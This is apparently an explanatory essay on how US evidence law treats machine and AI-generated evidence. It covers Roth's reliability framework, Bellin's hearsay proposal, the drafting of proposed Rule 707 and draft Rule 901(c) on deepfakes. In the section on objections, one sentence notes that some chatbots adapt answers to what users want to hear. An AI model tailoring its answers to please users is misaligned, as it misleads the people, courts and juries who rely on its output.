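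Roth also disagrees with Cheng and Nunn about human testimony. They would leave ordinary witnesses to the oath and cross-examination, while Roth wants to extend their reforms to people. When an eyewitness picks a suspect from a set of photographs, the answer depends partly on how the police arranged and showed the pictures. A defendant may be helped more by the police protocol and a recording of the session than by cross-examining someone who sincerely believes the identification. Cheng and Nunn also say that a perfume tester who sniffs two fragrances and declares them identical is giving witness-based evidence. Roth asks why that should matter, when the jury would still want to know how often the tester is wrong.

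Roth would drop the labels and ask, for each category of evidence, what jurors need to know to judge its worth. This avoids arguments about classification but gives less guidance. With Cheng and Nunn's list of exceptions, the parties would at least know in advance that an ordinary phone needs no special inquiry, whereas under Roth's approach somebody has to work that out first.

Roth later built on their work in her Cambridge chapter, where she accepts that pretrial discovery must partly replace questioning in court. She calls for bias checks, expert help for defendants who contest the results, and keeping a human in the loop, in addition to the testing and access she had already proposed. Roth points out that American law already imposes early checks on some human evidence, including eyewitness identifications and confessions, where mistakes tend to recur and have little to do with lying.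 Software is even better suited to such checks because the same program may run unchanged across many cases.

Roth proposes that defendants have access to the data used to train a machine-learning system, as well as the program that produced the evidence, and that they be able to use the state's own tools to look for evidence of innocence. As one of several options in the chapter, she also suggests that jurisdictions could require a human expert to vouch for a machine expert's results before the prosecution introduces them. That expert could be liable for injustices caused by errors. This is close to Coleman's "proximate witness" and would meet some of his concern that nobody takes responsibility for the accusation.

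### Could AI output count as hearsay?

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, sees a much smaller gap. His article *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution* is forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin finds American evidence rules mostly adequate. Experts who rely on an AI tool already have to demonstrate its reliability, and courts can deter and detect forgeries, including AI-generated ones. But no rule squarely stops a witness who is not an expert from repeating an AI's output, such as a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

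If the officer were repeating a neighbour's conclusion, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it. Bellin would therefore expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by artificial intelligence. He stresses that this would not exclude all such statements, and he considers the existing hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to separating the AI evidence courts should admit from the rest.

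In 2017, Roth argued against a hearsay-style ban partly because it would exclude good evidence and partly because a rule built around the oath and cross-examination would be hard to apply to machines.

Bellin's proposal avoids some of this because it covers only AI and would still let some AI statements in. The harder problem is whether hearsay rules suit machines. When a judge excludes the neighbour's remark, the party can call the neighbour, but nobody can swear in ChatGPT, so excluding its output might in practice make the party find an expert. That could be good, though a rule requiring an expert would achieve it more directly. Some hearsay exceptions would also transfer to machines better than others. The business records exception depends on routine, which machines have, whereas the excited utterance exception depends on how people behave under stress.

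Courts have occasionally applied the hearsay rule to machine output. In *Jianniney v. State* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court excluded driving estimates from the website MapQuest as hearsay. Roth cites the case among rulings that treat a human as the true declarant of machine output. The United Kingdom has a narrower rule for criminal cases, which Roth describes in her Cambridge chapter. If a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate, which may mean calling the person who entered it. This requirement does little about errors in the program itself, and the law still presumes that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

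Bellin treats AI output as hearsay, but like Roth, he thinks it should be seen as the AI's own statement. Litigants who call machine output hearsay usually attribute the statement to the programmer. Bellin's proposal might also provide one of the safeguards Roth wants. If an AI counted as a declarant, the opponent could presumably impeach it under the existing rules for absent people, for example with its inconsistent answers.

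Bellin and Roth disagree mainly about experts. Bellin thinks the rules work when an expert presents the AI's results, but Roth's most worrying cases involve exactly this kind of testimony. In the Hillary case, two rival DNA programs gave different answers after both had passed reliability hearings in many places. Extending the hearsay rule to a police officer's chat with ChatGPT would not address such cases.

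### Beyond machines

Bellin sees a narrower gap in the rules than Roth, who had already argued that it extends beyond machines. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth (2023) argues that the rules rely so heavily on cross-examination that they neglect any source whose flaws it cannot expose. These sources include animals as well as machines, as she had suggested in her reply to Cheng and Nunn. A dog that signals accelerant after a house fire may be responding to the smell, to its training or to unconscious cues from its handler, and a lawyer cannot cross-examine the dog to find out which.

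The essay also covers hearsay exceptions, which can let in statements by people who never come to court. The opponent cannot cross-examine these people, and Roth thinks the rules offer too little in place of cross-examination. She thinks even some witnesses who do appear, such as eyewitnesses and experts whose methods could be tested, receive too little scrutiny because lawyers and judges rely on cross-examination to expose problems.

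Roth argues that evidence law narrowed in the mid-nineteenth century, as attention shifted to insincerity, the human failing that cross-examination is best at exposing. She writes that the case for a right to scrutinise machine evidence might have been easier to make in 1823 than in 2023.

In 2017 Roth argued that machines needed safeguards because they resembled human witnesses in ways courts had missed. By 2023 she was treating them as the clearest example of a failure that also affects human witnesses. This wider claim incorporates Cheng and Nunn's point that the problem is not confined to machines, but it is harder to turn into rules. The federal committee was reluctant to delete one provision that it agreed was in the wrong place, and Roth would have it rethink how courts test a large share of all evidence.

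## How has the framework been used in debates over AI-generated and deepfake evidence?

Suppose a shop's security camera records a robbery, but the robber's face is a blur. The prosecution sharpens the footage with an AI program and tells the court so. Nobody disputes where the video came from, but the court has to decide whether the program recovered the robber's face or made up a plausible one, which is a question about reliability. Now suppose the prosecution offers a sharp video as the camera's original recording, and the defendant says that someone generated it with AI. The court has to decide whether a camera recorded the scene at all, which is a question about authenticity.

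The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) made the same distinction in its May 2026 report, between "an acknowledged product of AI" and a deepfake, and has drafted a separate rule for each. Roth has been closely involved with the rule on acknowledged output, proposed Rule 707. Her framework applies less obviously to deepfakes, because in 2017 she left doctored photographs to the law of authentication.

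Neither draft mentions AI enhancement, so an enhanced video might not be covered by either. Christina Cambo, a Florida defence lawyer, warned in her outline for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that if AI-enhanced evidence did not count as "machine-generated", a party could use Rule 901 and avoid the stricter test. A human analyst who reconstructed a face from a blur would probably be giving an expert opinion, so there is a good case for applying the expert standard to a program that does the same.

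### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a draft of Rule 707 in May 2025. The Standing Committee, which supervises it, agreed in June, and the draft came out in August. It required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony if the evidence would fall under that rule when given by a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

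The committee had in mind cases such as a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness, who offers no expert opinion.

After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee revised the draft on 7 May 2026. It replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", added a notice requirement and made an expert the usual way to prove reliability. It did not ask to publish the new version. James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested that technology experts examine it first, at the autumn meeting. The Standing Committee therefore received Rule 707 in June for information only. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

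The autumn meeting took place in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. The press coverage leaves the outcome for Rule 707 unclear. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bellin's abstract, which Legal Theory Blog posted on the day of the meeting, treated the proposal as dead after public comment, but this was premature because the committee had kept the revised version under study.

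### Roth's part in the drafting

Members of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules have acknowledged Roth's help. According to the committee's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), the chair, Judge Jesse Furman, introduced her at the 29 January hearing as someone who had worked with the committee "since the very beginning of our thinking about this subject". Capra, the reporter, thanked her for answering all his emails. She was also an invited guest at the May meeting. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* called her recommendations "especially influential".

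The committee's draft explanatory note does not cite Roth, but it has much in common with her work. It lists analytical error and uninterpretable processes among the dangers of AI. It suggests that opponents might impeach an AI system with its own inconsistent outputs, and that judges might warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable. The closest match is a passage on whether independent evaluators can get "meaningfully available research licenses", because Roth had proposed making such licences a condition of using software in court.

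At the January hearing, Roth argued that Rule 707 would close a loophole that lets a party avoid the reliability test by not calling an expert. She conceded that the loophole might be small but saw no reason why omitting a witness should make evidence easier to admit.

She also wanted the rule to cover any "black box process", whether or not it involved machine learning. Her example was TrueAllele, which she described as very complex even though it uses neither machine learning nor generative AI. John Rosenthal, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn, had just suggested limiting the rule to generative AI because older algorithms "haven't tended to be a problem to date". The conflicting DNA results in the Hillary case are a good counterexample to his claim.

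TrueAllele is nevertheless an awkward example for Rule 707, because the program's creator testified about its results in *Wakefield*. In federal court, such testimony would already fall under Rule 702, so Rule 707 would not apply. Rule 707 would have the most effect on programs whose results parties present without an expert, but many of the DNA disputes behind Roth's 2017 article involved expert testimony.

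When a committee member asked about the Sixth Amendment and *Smith v. Arizona*, Roth replied that the proposal would neither widen nor narrow the confrontation right. The committee could accept her argument about reliability without deciding that a machine is a witness.

### Her requests and the revised text

Several of the changes Roth supported appear in the May revision, but her preferred scope does not.

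| What Roth supported | The May 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| No exemption for simple scientific instruments | Exemption removed |
| Judicial notice for output that is not reasonably open to dispute | Facts open to judicial notice fall outside the rule |
| A notice requirement | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Rule 702's own wording, including "more likely than not" | The four requirements set out in full, with the burden on the party offering the evidence; the standard of proof appears only in the note |
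| Coverage of any black box process | Coverage of "artificial intelligence" only |

Judicial notice lets a court accept a fact without formal proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it. Roth thought judicial notice would handle familiar technology better than an undefined exemption for simple instruments. Capra added that Florida and New York already name geolocation data in their judicial notice rules. Roth suggested that the committee's note could explain what else might qualify.

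These matches do not prove that Roth caused the changes. Furman himself raised the idea of a notice requirement at the hearing, and Roth observed a "pretty clear consensus" among commentators against the simple-instruments exemption. The committee had also rejected her earlier suggestion to exempt technology that the public generally knows to be reliable.

The drafters agreed with the many commentators who found "machine-generated" too broad. Law360 reported that Roth would have preferred "computer-generated conclusions". The revised draft borrows a definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It is unclear whether this includes TrueAllele, a genotyping program. The committee's note also describes AI as drawing inferences from existing data, which TrueAllele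 does, but a prosecutor could argue that a match statistic does not influence any environment. Under Roth's wording, the parties could skip that argument and address whether the program works.

### The demand for an expert

Under the revised rule, a party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances", such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Some commentators had wanted an expert in every case, while others thought good testing could be enough.

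This presumption is in tension with Roth's 2017 article, where she argued that human testimony about a machine can be unnecessary or insufficient. Even a well-tested program would usually need an expert to testify about it, and that expert might satisfy the judge even though the defence had never run the program with different assumptions. In its note, the committee asks judges to consider whether the opponent has had access, but the rule does not require it. The revision does not flatly contradict Roth's later work, however, because her Cambridge chapter lists having a human expert vouch for a machine as one option for lawmakers.

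The expert's role under the revised rule is to persuade the judge to admit the evidence. If the judge admits it, the party could show the output to the jury without calling the expert again. The committee recognised that this may make the evidence harder for an opponent to attack. Its suggestions about impeachment and jury warnings, which resemble Roth's own safeguards, are meant for this situation.

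The committee would usually have judges reject the output of a system that nobody can explain. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This test is sensible for a system that reports whether two faces match, but weaker for DNA software because, as Roth points out, validation studies cannot easily confirm the size of a match statistic.

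### Objections to Rule 707

Many objections at the January hearing were about cost. Kaitlyn Stone, a litigator at Barnes & Thornburg, asked how a party could prove that a chatbot's answer rested on sufficient facts when the developer keeps its training data secret. A subpoena would lead to a legal fight, and even the developer might not be able to explain the answer. Because some chatbots adapt to what their users want to hear, the other side might also demand every prompt the user had ever entered.

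Robert Friedman of King & Spalding worried about timing. The civil procedure rules require parties to disclose expert opinions in detail well before trial, but this duty does not clearly cover a machine's conclusion offered without an expert. A party might simply list a printout as an exhibit and attach a certificate. Friedman wanted the committee to wait until it could coordinate with the committee on civil procedure. Roth understood a joint project to be a "non-starter", but she thought judges could count poor disclosure against a party trying to prove reliability.

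On cost, she answered that judges already deal with source code, training data and validation whenever an expert uses software, so Rule 707 would require nothing new. This is convincing where a party has left out an expert to avoid scrutiny, but less so for output that now reaches juries unchallenged, because the rule would give opponents a new reason to demand a hearing. Stone's chatbot example also shows why a hearing might be worthwhile, since the rule is meant to keep an answer from the jury if nobody can establish that it is reliable.

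Other critics thought the August 2025 text covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that a literal reading would make a computer printout "machine-generated evidence", and Cambo asked about MRI scans. Roth replied that the rule would apply only to conclusions that would require expert testimony if a person gave them. That answers the objection about ordinary printouts, though some medical images may need more argument.

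Rule 707 would also leave out AI that does the work of non-experts. Mark Abramowitz, who represents plaintiffs in product liability cases, described companies that plan to use AI to answer and catalogue customer complaints. If the program records "heartburn" when the caller reported chest pain, the company's files will understate what it knew about a dangerous drug. But a human clerk who sorted complaints would not be an expert, and Abramowitz agreed with Capra that Rule 707 would not apply. The record would still be credibility-dependent in Roth's sense, since its value depends on whether the program recorded the complaint correctly.

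Another objection was that Rule 707 would encourage the practice it was meant to control. Rosenthal called it a hole that lawyers would "drive a truck through" to get evidence admitted without an expert. In a letter to the committee on 16 February, Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". She was right about the law, but a rule specifically about evidence offered without an expert might still draw attention to an option that few lawyers had considered. The revised draft requires an expert, which answers Rosenthal's objection better than Roth's letter did.

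Some lawyers objected to applying a standard written for human testimony to machines. William Carlucci, also of Barnes & Thornburg, asked whether the "testimony" tested under Rule 702 would be the machine's output or the words of the person presenting it. A submission in the January hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the drafters to write standards for machines instead of making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The revision partly addresses this objection by applying the four requirements to "the evidence". Judges could therefore test a machine's conclusion under Rule 707 even if they thought only people can testify.

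The committee has not decided whether it needs a rule. A few commentators told it to wait because they saw no current problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, replied that AI evidence without expert testimony was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been more willing to wait on deepfakes. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts that in 2025 the committee chose to keep a draft rule in reserve without publishing it for comment. The aim is to have a rule ready if courts start to need one.

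Under the existing Rule 901, a witness who knows about a recording can usually authenticate it by saying that it is genuine. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the challenger succeeded, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial.

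At the second step, the committee expects that a knowledgeable witness will usually not be enough, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. Roth shares this worry about sincere but mistaken witnesses in general.

The draft does not directly address the "liar's dividend", the risk that people will dismiss genuine recordings because deepfakes exist. The committee thinks judges can already control this risk. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

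There is little evidence about how often federal courts face deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), describes a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the 931 judges who responded (45 per cent of those surveyed), fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey results exclude fakes that nobody noticed. One judge described a Texas prosecution in which an informant had given the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court at the informant's sentencing for obstruction.

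Nobody has established that generative AI produced the Texas material. If the informant used ordinary editing software, draft Rule 901(c) would not have applied, although the harm to the defendant would have been the same. The committee has asked whether the rule should cover all AI, but it would still not cover forgeries made by hand.

At the October meeting, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. The law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier raise a related concern in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They write that the evidence rules assume judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic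 media well enough for the process to work. Draft Rule 901(c) raises the standard of proof, but a judge still has to decide whether the media is genuine.

### What Roth's framework adds to deepfake disputes

Roth's account of black box dangers doesn't help much with the basic question in a deepfake case, which is whether the claimed source produced the recording at all. It describes how a machine source can mislead. If someone generates a false robbery video and says it came from a shop camera, the main deception is that person's claim about where the video came from. A reliable video generator would make the forgery more convincing, and the camera's error rate is irrelevant because the camera didn't record the video.

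Her framework becomes useful when a party relies on another machine to settle the dispute. Suppose detection software classifies the robbery video as probably fake. The value of that result depends on the software, so the opponent needs to know how often it is wrong and whether anyone has tested it on similar footage. Rule 707 could apply if a party offered the result to the jury without an expert. It would not strictly bind the judge's own ruling on authenticity, because judges may consider inadmissible material when deciding whether to admit evidence. An unreliable detector could therefore influence that ruling without meeting the standard that would apply before the jury.

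Digital watermarks and provenance records, which are meant to show where a file came from, raise the same problem because they are also machine conveyances when a party offers them as true. Anderson told the committee that each company runs its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable. A court that relied on such a record would need the independent testing and access that Roth wants for DNA software.

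Roth's emphasis on access before trial could also help people who suspect a forgery but cannot yet prove it. Capra has proposed a list of facts that might support a challenge under draft Rule 901(c), including abnormal metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. A defendant who has only a copy of a video may be unable to check most of these. The May draft requires challengers to give notice but does not require the other side to hand over the original file or the device that supposedly recorded it.
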